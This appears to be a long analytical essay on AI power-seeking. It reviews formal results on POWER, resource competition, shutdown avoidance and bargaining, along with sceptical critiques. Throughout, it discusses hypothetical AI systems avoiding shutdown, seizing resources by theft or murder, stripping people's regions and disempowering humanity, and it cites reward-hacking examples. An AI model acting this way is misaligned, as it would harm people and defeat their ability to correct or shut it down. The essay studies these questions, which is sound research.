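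The published experiments start the AI with a random policy, which prepares the human for any move the AI might make. This is a milder assumption than a fixed routine. Harris and Suo found in early tests that the human usually did worse if it had learned alongside an AI with a fixed routine, and the one-step game suggests why. Suppose the robot has always cleaned downstairs, so the human picks its room without considering what would happen if the robot went upstairs. Once the robot pursues an unrelated goal, it goes downstairs half the time, and the human gets 2/3. The other half of the time it goes upstairs, and the human gets 1/2. The average is 7/12, or about 0.583, compared with 0.617 for a human who expected random moves.

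Harris conceded in the comments that the definition has little to offer when two agents are evenly matched, because the framework can model only a human facing a vastly superior AI. A reader had asked about chess and Go, where players value central or flexible positions because they can't predict the opponent and want to be able to respond. Harris guessed that if one player moved at random and the other had a reasonable range of goals about which pieces to hold, high-POWER positions would often be those with the most available moves, but he had not tested this. He also thought it would be interesting to relax the assumption of full information, which keeps the problem tractable. The result could depend heavily on how much the human can find out, since knowing the AI's goal restores the human's full 2/3 in the one-step game.

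### What the correlations leave out

A reader asked Harris what α and β would mean for a person who builds an AI to help construct a house. He answered that β would be calculated over every possible arrangement of matter. To illustrate α, he said that if the person and the AI both want a swimming pool, a big hole in the backyard has high POWER for both.

The house example also supports Harris and Suo's warning against using β to measure alignment outside the experiments. Nearly all arrangements of matter are rubble, and the person and the AI would presumably agree that rubble is a bad house. This agreement alone could push β close to 1, even if the AI's favourite design had no doors and was useless to the person. The uniform random rewards in the experiments mostly avoid this problem, because no large class of states is worthless to everyone. For the same reason, the thresholds of 0.2 and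 0.3 are hard to translate into a target for a real system.

### Whether the set-up invites competition

Andréa Morris, a science journalist and graduate student, argues that the design of the experiments helps to produce the conflict. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), she writes that Harris and Suo's work and similar studies "may structure conditions conducive to instrumental convergence manifesting as zero-sum competition". She doesn't deny that agents with different goals will value some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their autonomy, but she argues that this leads to fighting only in environments that provoke it. Humans live by consuming other organisms, and she thinks they build the same rivalry into the worlds in which they train and test AI. In her account, plants and algae, which make their own food, compete much less aggressively.

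These experiments are not zero-sum. Neither agent receives any reward for beating the other, and in the one-step game the AI's second move raises the sum of the two POWERs from 70/60 to 77/60. Inherited predatory instincts don't explain much either, since a robot that chooses its floor by coin toss has none and still harms the human just as much as a robot with a goal.

But Morris is right that the environment matters, and her complaint is more convincing when it is about joint rewards. Harris and Suo chose to make every reward depend on both agents' positions. If each agent's reward depends only on its own move, and neither can get in the other's way, the conflict disappears. The soundproof rooms are thus an example of what Harris and Suo hoped someone would find, a setting where unrelated goals do no harm. Both conditions are necessary, though, because separate rewards protect the human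 only while there is enough room for both agents.

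## The case from scarce resources

The agents on Harris and Suo's boards never use anything up, so the human can enter a cell once the AI leaves it. But much of what agents need in the real world does get used up. A joule of energy or an hour of computing time that one agent uses is no longer available to the other. An older argument for conflict starts from this fact, and it requires neither joint rewards nor a narrow corridor. Almost any goal takes matter, energy, money or computing power, so agents with unrelated goals will want the same resources, and there may not be enough for both.

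### How much an agent would want

In his talk on the basic AI drives, Omohundro said that a system gathering resources has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies this to his chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has a reason to hurry, because resources it acquires sooner will serve it for longer, and whoever gets them first can keep others out. If someone else already holds the resources, the robot has reason to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument does not establish which of these methods, including trade, would serve the robot best.

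Bostrom argued that even a machine with no rivals and no status to keep up would not stop once it had enough resources to run its own mind, because mature technology would let it turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. It could also acquire them with little effort, since a single spacecraft able to copy itself could start settling a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to plan for it and defend it. His most extreme case is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent will carry on as long as nothing else is worth more to it.

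Bostrom limited this claim to agents that can expand easily and face no serious rivals. An agent with poorer technology might find expansion not worth the resources it would take, and one that starts late might find that others have claimed everything within reach.

The argument so far shows only that an agent would benefit from having more resources. This would hurt people only if the agent also wanted the resources they are using, even though there is far more matter and energy elsewhere.

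### Stripping a region the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model for working out when a powerful agent would leave part of the world alone. The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, though it may hold some back. It then picks an action in each region from those that the resources there allow. An action changes the region's state and may use up resources or add new ones to the pool. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a plan that gives the highest possible total score.

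The agent might act in a region because it cares what the region is like, or only because it wants the resources there. These reasons can be separated because regions affect each other only through the resource pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the agent indifferent to a region if every state of that region adds the same amount to the agent's total score.

They also define a "cheap lunch", which is a series of actions in a region that brings in new resources and gives back whatever the agent put in. A "free lunch" requires no resources up front. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition, read strictly, excludes this example because it requires every step to return what went into it.

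They prove three theorems. Theorem 1 says that if the agent has a best plan that leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, at least one equally good plan takes resources from that region, so nobody can rule out that the agent will do so. Theorem 2 says that if the new resources would also let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them, every best plan takes something from the region. Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Every best plan still takes the resources if they would improve the rest of the world by more than the difference between the region's best and worst states, by the agent's own scoring.

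The agent will therefore leave a region alone only if extracting the region's resources would use up at least as much as it yields, the agent has no better use for them elsewhere, or it cares about the region at least as much as about what it would gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of symbols, each 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the symbol into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions may count for more than 1s in others.

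Suppose there are three regions of four symbols each. People live in the first, which reads 1010, and the agent gives it no weight. The agent values 1s in the other two regions equally, and those regions contain four 1s and four 0s between them. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of the 0s elsewhere to flip the other two, which leaves it with six 1s. If it burns the people's four symbols instead, it can flip all four 0s and have eight. It would give up the two extra 1s only if it valued the people's region at least that much.

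Getting the agent to care about the people's region may not help them. If the agent gives any weight to 1s there, it wants more of them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that it will leave at most one 0 in the region. People who need the pattern 1010 lose whether or not the agent cares about their region. To be safe, they need an agent that values keeping the region roughly as it is.

The people would also be safer if the agent's goal had a limit. An agent that wanted only six 1s could get them without touching the people's region, so Theorem 2 would no longer apply. Theorem 1 would still apply, because the agent would have no reason to spare the region. An agent like Bostrom's paperclip counter would also find some small use for the energy. The strongest version of the result therefore requires an agent that can always use one more unit.

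### Whether abundance protects people

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundant energy elsewhere isn't enough to protect Earth, because an agent can take both. Someone who expects the agent to spare Earth has to show that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day (roughly 3 kilowatt-hours) and holds about ten times that much energy in living matter, and humans already extract a surplus from it with much weaker technology.

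The reply is right about abundance, but the model may understate the time and effort needed to strip Earth of its resources. The agent can act in every region at every step, so dealing with Earth never delays it elsewhere unless it runs short of resources. A real system might have more useful things to do first. It would also face people who resist, whereas in the model people appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model handles other agents only if the agent can predict what they will do. They add that the agent would trade with people as long as it gained more from trading than from taking.

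Much also depends on the size of Δu. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the model, he has a large Δu, and Omohundro's chess robot has a Δu of zero. We can use Theorem 3 to predict what each of them will do, but not which of them a future AI will resemble.

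### Constant-sum games

Stavrianos and Turner's theorem does cover several players who all make choices. It concerns Bayesian games, in which each player privately learns its own goal and knows only the probabilities of the others' goals. All players then act at once. In symbols, Stavrianos's definition of a player's POWER is

POWER(i) = E[ max f(i, a) ]

Here f(i, a) is the reward player i can expect from action a, given the player's goal and the strategies of the other players. The maximum is over actions, and the average E is over the player's goals.

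In a constant-sum game, the players' POWERs add up to at least the constant total, c. A player's best action is worth at least as much as whatever the player actually does, so its POWER is at least its actual expected reward. The players' actual rewards add up to c in every outcome, so their POWERs add up to at least c. The two sums are equal only if every player is playing a best response for each of its possible goals.

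Matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, shows where the excess comes from. Alice gets 1 if the choices match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c = 1. If both always play heads, Alice wins every time and her POWER is 1. But Bob could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. The sum counts the reward Bob loses by his mistake twice, once in his POWER because he could correct the mistake, and once in Alice's because she can exploit it. If both play heads 60% of the time, the sum is 1.2. It falls to 1 only when both play heads 50% of the time.

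Stavrianos used the term power-scarcity for the broader idea that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. He suggested that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This fits Turner's earlier Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, which holds that if an AI's goal is not aligned with human goals, the best way to pursue it will tend to be catastrophic for people because it involves seeking power. Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. He argued that two agents can seek power for a while without meeting, but that they eventually get in each other's way, even if neither bears the other ill will. He allowed for exceptions, such as a goal that an agent achieves best by doing nothing.

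The theorem does not show that POWER becomes scarcer every time a player improves. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin while Bob plays heads 60% of the time. Her POWER is 0.6 and his is 0.5, for a total of 1.1. Alice then notices Bob's habit and plays heads every time, which raises her average winnings from 0.5 to 0.6. But Bob could now beat her every time by playing tails, so his POWER rises to 1 and the total to 1.6. Bob's POWER falls only when Alice becomes harder to exploit, and her new strategy is easier to exploit. The conjecture is more plausible as a claim about how very capable players eventually play than about each improvement along the way.

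A reader commented that the theorem mostly restates the obvious, since playing better in a constant-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had at first wrongly expected the players' POWERs to add up to the same total however they played. He also valued a proof that used the same notion of power as the earlier results about single agents. The reader went back to the post, realised he had missed the double counting, and became slightly more enthusiastic, but still thought it should have given more space to scarcity. His complaint was reasonable, because the proof uses little more than the definition, and the post does not prove the interesting claim about AI.

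### The missing middle

In a two-player constant-sum game, one player's reward determines the other's exactly, and the correlation between their rewards is −1. When goals are independent, the correlation is 0, so the game is not constant-sum. Stavrianos described a spectrum from identical to opposed rewards and left the cases in between to further research. No theorem seems to cover them yet.

In a follow-up, he looked for a way to measure where a game lies on this spectrum. If uᵢ(a) is player i's reward when the players' combined actions are a, then

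Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ max Σ uᵢ ≤ Σ max uᵢ

Stavrianos called these the coordination-alignment inequalities. The left side is the total the players actually receive, the middle is the highest total they could receive together, and the right side is the total they would receive if each could have its own favourite outcome at the same time. A gap between the left and the middle comes from poor coordination. He proposed the gap between the middle and the right as a measure of how far the players' goals conflict.

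The one-step game with the person and the cleaning robot has four outcomes, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each agent's favourite outcome is worth 4/5 on average, so the right-hand total is 1.6. The best joint outcome is worth 1.6 if the goals are identical, about 1.42 if they are independent and exactly 1 if they are opposed. The gaps are 0, about 0.18 and 0.6, so independent goals are closer to identical than to opposed. This is only one game, and Stavrianos did not manage to connect the measure to the scarcity of POWER.

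A more basic problem with adding up rewards is that each player's scale is arbitrary. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* explains that, in game theory, multiplying one player's rewards by 100 doesn't change the game, because that player's preferences stay the same. But the rewards of a constant-sum game then no longer have a constant sum. A total of several players' POWERs therefore means something only once someone has decided how to compare their scales.

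### Dividing 100 units

The argument from resources does not require constant-sum goals, because shares of a fixed stock already have a constant sum. Suppose a person and an AI must divide 100 units of electricity. The person wants to heat greenhouses, the AI wants to compute digits of π, and neither cares about the other's project. If the person gets x units, the AI gets 100 − x.

If every unit is equally useful, the person's reward is x and the AI's is 100 − x. Their preferences over shares are exactly opposed, although their terminal goals are unrelated. If each agent's POWER is proportional to its share, the POWER correlation α over all possible divisions is −1, compared with about −0.5 on the nine-cell board.

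However, the agents may get less out of each additional unit. Suppose each agent's reward is the square root of its share. Each still wants a larger share, and α rises only to about −0.93, but they now have much less reason to fight. An even split gives each of them √50, or about 7.1. If they fight for everything and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect half of √100, which is 5, so both would rather split the electricity. When every unit was equally useful, the split and the fight were both worth 50, so the agents had reason to prefer the split only if fighting did damage.

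*“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* generalises this point. A transfer that is zero-sum in units of a resource is often far from zero-sum in what those units are worth to people. The post calls a game completely adversarial if every outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. Once players can gamble, a game meets this definition only if the players' possible rewards lie on a straight line, as they did when every unit was equally useful.

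Diminishing returns also make an agent less willing to take risks for the last few units. Say the AI already has 90 units and could try to seize the remaining 10, at the risk of losing everything. If it values every unit equally, the attempt is worthwhile at any risk below 10%. If its reward is the square root of its units, the risk has to be below about 5%. This caution fades when an agent stakes only a small part of what it has, so diminishing returns discourage all-out fights more than small thefts. A commenter on the post observed that someone with £10,000 would value an even chance of £100 about as much as a certain £50.

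If extra units eventually become useless, there may be nothing to fight over. If a person can use 30 of 100 units and an AI can use 40, 30 are left over. An agent like Bostrom's paperclip counter always gets some value from extra units, but so little that a small loss or risk would deter it from taking them.

The conflict also weakens if the stock can grow. Suppose the 100 units become 150 if the person and the AI leave each other in peace, but remain 100 if they fight. Even if every unit is equally useful, both prefer getting 75 units each to a 50% chance of winning all 100. They still disagree about how to divide the 150, and an AI that was certain to win would rather take the 100 than accept 75. It would prefer an even split only if peace made the stock grow to more than 200.

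That example assumes that growth depends on both the human and the AI. If each unit doubles every year no matter who holds it, 10 units that the AI seizes today become 80 in three years, and waiting only reduces what it gains. Omohundro expects systems to move early for this reason. Growth gives an agent a reason to leave the other party with something only if the growth depends on that party.

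## The objection that the result does not carry over to real AI systems

In the grid experiments, a computer draws the agents' goals at random and the AI pursues its goal perfectly. Companies train real AI systems for particular purposes, and the trained systems make mistakes. Sceptics therefore doubt that anyone can predict what a real system will do from results about random goals. They mostly direct this objection at the theorem by Turner and colleagues that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

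### One off switch and three benches

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a workshop and settle at one of three benches. It is so patient that only its final state matters. Its reward function assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states in some order, so there are 24 possible reward functions. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them and a bench does in the other 18, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions.

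The proof works by swapping rewards. In any order where shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with that of the first bench makes staying on optimal. Different starting orders lead to different swapped orders, so staying on must be optimal for at least as many orders as shutdown is. Repeating the swap with the other two benches gives the ratio of three to one. This ratio holds for any four rewards that are all different.

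Turner and colleagues generalise this. One set of possible futures contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. Suppose the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can reach each set only through the corresponding action. Then for any reward function, the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. This holds at every discount factor. Complicated environments rarely contain exact copies, so they also prove a version whose conditions are easier to meet, for agents that care only about long-run average reward. In one of their examples, the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of end states within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards to the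 game's states therefore make it optimal not to die immediately.

An action that leads to a state with higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Every final destination that can be reached from the northeastern state can also be reached from the northern one, along with one more. But going north is a detour for most goals, and going northeast is optimal for two thirds of uniformly drawn reward functions.

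Optimality is also a strong assumption. In another example from Turner and colleagues, the path on the right leads to three end states and the path on the left to two, but two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The right has more POWER, but an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions, and would do better on the left. Turner and colleagues suggest calculating POWER from the policies an agent knows, though their theorems cover only optimal policies.

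They conjectured, but did not prove, that very far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also acknowledged that their "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Much of the sceptics' case builds on this concession.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad objects to an argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some misaligned agents will then seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe.

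In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

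Carlsmith's argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But an agent with several goals may reject a useful means to one goal because it conflicts with another, just as Thorstad would not rob a bank. And people who do pursue money or influence usually stop far short of world domination, partly because most people find it unappealing.

One could try to bridge the gap by arguing that misaligned agents will lack such restraints. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow humanity. The argument works only if the agent puts far too little weight on human disempowerment, or values some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh the harm.

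Training has sometimes gone wrong in practice. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to value collecting keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad doubts that errors like these would become catastrophic in broadly trained systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence told only to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

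The reply shows that the model could identify what a reasonable person would want. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had tools and a task to finish, since a system can identify what people value without giving it much weight. Thorstad makes a good case that the old examples come from very simple agents, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment Carlsmith's argument requires.

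### What the theorem leaves open

Thorstad also considers whether the theorem itself could supply the missing step, and first objects that it supports the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an AI that is already pursuing something disastrous, but not why the AI would pursue it in the first place. An agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales, also does better with more POWER.

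His next objection uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem, most reward functions make it optimal to go there. In the workshop example, with 30 sheep-counting states and three benches, going to Dreamland would be optimal for 30/33 of randomly drawn goals, or about 91%.

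Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad choices. If Dreamland works, there is an easy way to make agents harmless. If it doesn't, presumably a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are all much the same and value them alike. But then we can't predict what the agent will do at an ordinary off switch by counting states either.

Defenders can answer that hardly any goal would distinguish between sheep-counting states, while many goals distinguish between the things a working robot can do, such as building a house, curing a disease or making paperclips. That seems right to me for the goals people worry about, but defenders who say this can no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goal. The number of states matters only to the extent that the goals being considered distinguish between them.

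Thorstad's last objection is that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent that most values being shut down will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of its rewards would have made it stay on. His example is someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. The helper values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and if blackmail and murder are also possible, most rearrangements favour a crime. It doesn't follow that the helper narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because upbringing does not assign values to possible acts at random.

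This is the most damaging of his objections because it applies to any count of goals, in any environment. It also relies on the comparison between training and upbringing. We can count on the helper's decency because ordinary people reliably learn it. The example can't settle the empirical question of whether AI training teaches restraint as reliably.

### How far power can be ranked

The philosopher Christian Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much. He notes that Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow found a lack of support for convergent power-seeking, which is different from a case against it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he sets out to prove a version of the claim that doesn't depend on rewards arriving step by step.

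His agent moves through a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each plan it could follow produces a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the final outcomes. An agent in a more powerful position can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random under deliberately weak assumptions. Any utility function is as likely to be the agent's as the one produced by swapping the utilities of two outcomes, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certain to care about something.

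Tarsney then compares four ways in which one position could be more powerful than another:

| The more powerful position | A random agent choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| offers every lottery the other does, and more | is more likely to choose it |
| extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | is almost certain to choose it |
| offers every lottery the other does, and more, once some outcomes trade places | is at least as likely to choose it |
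| extends the other's range in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | is more likely to choose it |

All-purpose resources such as money or computing power extend the range of outcomes an agent can achieve in almost every direction, because they raise its chance of success whatever it is trying to do. Survival fits the simplest comparison, since an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so survival shouldn't shrink its range. An agent may also accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, so the results also apply to choices that carry risk.

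But nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others, and in those cases it may be that none of the four comparisons applies. Tarsney proves that no better definition could cover every such case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

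An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the power to rule out that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the power to promote it, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. If we know nothing about which outcomes an agent likes, it could have either kind of goal. So we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing whether it is likely to be easy or hard to please.

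The one important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. For every agent of this kind, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis will predict much more about agents with a realistic chance of such power than about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life. How much the thesis predicts about an AI therefore depends heavily on how capable one expects the AI to be compared with everyone around it. Harris and Suo's model of an AI that far outpaces the human is closer to the case where the thesis predicts most.

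Even then, more power for one agent need not mean less for another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he leaves the exact conditions to later work.

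### More choices, or less left to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts by granting that the desires of an AI, which he calls Sia, might be random, and asks which choices they would make rational. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Predicting whether Sia will seek resources likewise requires knowing what drawbacks the attempt would have by her own standards. Superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make those drawbacks small, because they depend on what Sia wants, and nobody knows what that is.

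Carlsmith writes that power is useful for reaching objectives "almost by definition". He treats power as a matter of how many options an agent has, and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". Gallow would say that if power simply means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, since more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them.

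Carlsmith's claim does not assume that goals are random. He argues that if an AI is already misbehaving in pursuit of a bad objective, it will generally have some incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. The name "options-seeking" suits this claim because it doesn't imply that the AI wants to dominate. The claim leaves open how strong the incentive is and how often AIs will have such objectives.

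Gallow proves that in a single decision, if Sia's desires for different outcomes are independent and equally likely to fall above or below the same average, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. This is consistent with the workshop example. Under a random goal, shutdown is as likely to rank above any given bench as below it, but it is the best of the four options only a quarter of the time. A first step shared by many plans can therefore be likely even when no single plan is.

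Gallow accepts this for decisions made in several stages. He finds that random desires favour choices that lead to more choices later, leave less to chance, and preserve Sia's desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. For example, keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive could leave more to chance than ending its life, and improving Sia's mind could make her future choices harder to predict.

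The preference for more choices can conflict with the preference for leaving less to chance. When critics raised this with Gallow, he answered that he had no idea which would outweigh the other in a particular case. Small examples suggest that either can. Suppose one door leads to two choices with certain results, and another leads to three choices that could each turn out in thousands of ways. Each of the three is then worth about the average. The agent should take the first door whenever at least one of the two certain results is better than average. That happens three times in four, so the agent should usually take the door with fewer choices.

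But if one choice leads to shutdown, and shutdown counts as a single certain outcome, the agent is at least as likely to prefer staying on as shutting down. Each uncertain option alone has an even chance of being better than shutdown, and having several can only raise the chance that at least one is. In the workshop, the robot stays on three times in four if it can choose its bench, and half the time if chance assigns one. So Gallow's bias against uncertainty weakens the argument that an agent would avoid shutdown, but doesn't reverse it. The bias does more to weaken the argument that an agent would take over, because taking over would leave it with many options but also with much it can't predict.

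Gallow concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. He suggests that critics who object to how he assigns probabilities to desires should propose a better method.

### Putting the past into the state

Gallow also distinguishes small worlds from grand worlds. In a small-world decision, two different acts can lead to exactly the same outcome. In a grand-world decision they can't, because the outcome includes the act that produced it. He thinks real decisions are grand-world decisions. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to take a break from its calculations to turn people into computers, and a model that describes outcomes only by the finished digits would wrongly rule out that preference.

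This causes a serious problem for POWER. On the nine-cell board, a short-sighted agent has a POWER of 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the centre. In every cell, the agent can attempt four moves or stay put. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the five actions lead to only three different states.

If the state also includes a log of every action the agent has attempted, and each state still has an independent random reward, then walking into the left wall and walking into the top wall lead to different states, because the log records them differently. Every state leads to five new ones, so POWER is 5/6 everywhere. POWER is also the same everywhere for far-sighted agents, because every state is followed by a tree of new states with the same shape, each with its own random reward. The shutdown state has as much POWER as any other if the log keeps recording commands that the switched-off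 robot doesn't carry out.

Harris and Suo's result would also disappear if joint states recorded both agents' attempted moves. Each agent's POWER would then be the same in every joint state, so the POWER correlation α would have no variation to measure. The physical board would be unchanged, and the log would only add details for the random goals to depend on.

One might object that complete logs are a silly way to describe a board. An agent with a goal drawn at random over them would prefer one sequence of bumps into walls to another for no reason. Its behavior would look random, and nobody would build it to do a job. Useful goals mostly concern results, and many different routes lead to the same result.

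I find this answer convincing for most practical purposes, but it assumes that the agent's goal ignores whatever details the modeller leaves out of the state. POWER therefore measures how useful a position is only for goals that depend on the features the modeller has included. People also care about some of the omitted details, such as whether an AI got its result honestly. An AI trained to care about that would have goals that depend on its own past actions, and predictions from a model that records only positions on a board would be wrong about what it will do.

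### What reward does in training

In the grid experiments and in Turner's theorem, the reward function is the agent's goal by definition. In training, however, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the system so that actions followed by high reward become more common. That leaves open what the trained system wants, if it wants anything.

Turner himself raised this point in a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that training a system with a reward signal does not, by default, produce a system whose goal is to get reward. In a simple case, trainers rewarded the key-hoarding agent for opening chests, and it came to value keys, which had usually led to reward.

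The theorem counts the reward functions for which an action is optimal. If a trained system isn't optimising its reward function, we can't infer what most trained systems would do from the fact that most reward functions favour staying on. We would have to count the goals that training tends to produce, and nobody has a list of them.

The point offers only limited comfort, though, because if reward doesn't become the goal, a developer can't be sure that an excellent reward function will produce an excellent goal. The chest-opening reward was fine, yet the agent learned a different goal. Turner's warning therefore undermines quick arguments for safety as well as for danger.

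### The premise each side needs

The theorem predicts what a real system will do only if the process that gives the system its goal is about equally likely to produce every rearrangement of that goal, or at least is not strongly biased towards the harmless ones. The sceptics' objection depends on training having this strong bias.

The workshop shows how large. If every order of the four rewards is equally likely, the robot prefers shutdown a quarter of the time. Now suppose that training makes each order that favours shutdown w times as likely as each order that doesn't. The chance that the robot prefers shutdown becomes

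w/(w + 3)

This exceeds one half when w is greater than 3, but it reaches 99% only at w = 297. With 99 benches instead of three, w must be 9,801 to reach 99%. If training had to rule out unwanted goals one at a time, a richer world would make the sceptics' premise much harder to satisfy.

Thorstad in effect uses the story of the old lady to claim that training doesn't work like this. Someone who has learned to care about other people rejects robbery, blackmail and murder all at once, and would reject a new crime without another lesson. If AI systems learn values in the same general way, w grows along with the number of bad options, but it may not if they learn narrower habits that happen to fit their training.

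In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár explored a position in between. They assume that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training does not determine the agent's goal in situations it did not cover, so the earlier counting argument can apply there. Sceptics can reply that what a system learns in one situation also affects how it behaves in others, so the goals consistent with its training are not all equally likely.

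Developers have reason to be cautious even if they aren't certain that an AI will seek power. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, although he takes no position on whether real AI goals will be anything like random. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking. That is a good reason to reject confident predictions of disaster, but it doesn't give a developer confidence that a particular system is safe.

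Harris and Suo's result also requires the two goals to be unrelated to each other. An AI trained on human writing and human feedback probably has a goal that carries some information about what people want, which would put the reward correlation β above 0, though how far above is unknown.

A goal that comes from training and is far from random can still cause conflict. Somebody chose the box-counting robot's goal with care, yet the robot still stands in the aisle. Anyone who knows the goal and the layout of the warehouse can predict this without a theorem about most goals. The dispute matters most for systems whose goals nobody can read, and neither side has yet established its premise for those systems.

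## The case that trade and bargaining can outweigh the conflict

A person and an AI with competing claims to a fixed stock of resources still share an interest in avoiding a fight, because fighting would destroy some of those resources. Political scientists use this reasoning to explain why most disputes between states never become wars. If it also applies to AI, a person and an AI with unrelated goals could be in conflict over resources without becoming violent.

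### The deals that beat a war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two parties can divide a stock of resources by agreement or fight for all of it, and fighting uses some of it up.

Suppose the stock is one unit, the AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and the human 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7, and the human the rest, is better than war for both. The range is 0.2 wide, which is the total war would destroy. Such a range exists whenever war would destroy something and both sides agree about the odds, however little their goals have in common.

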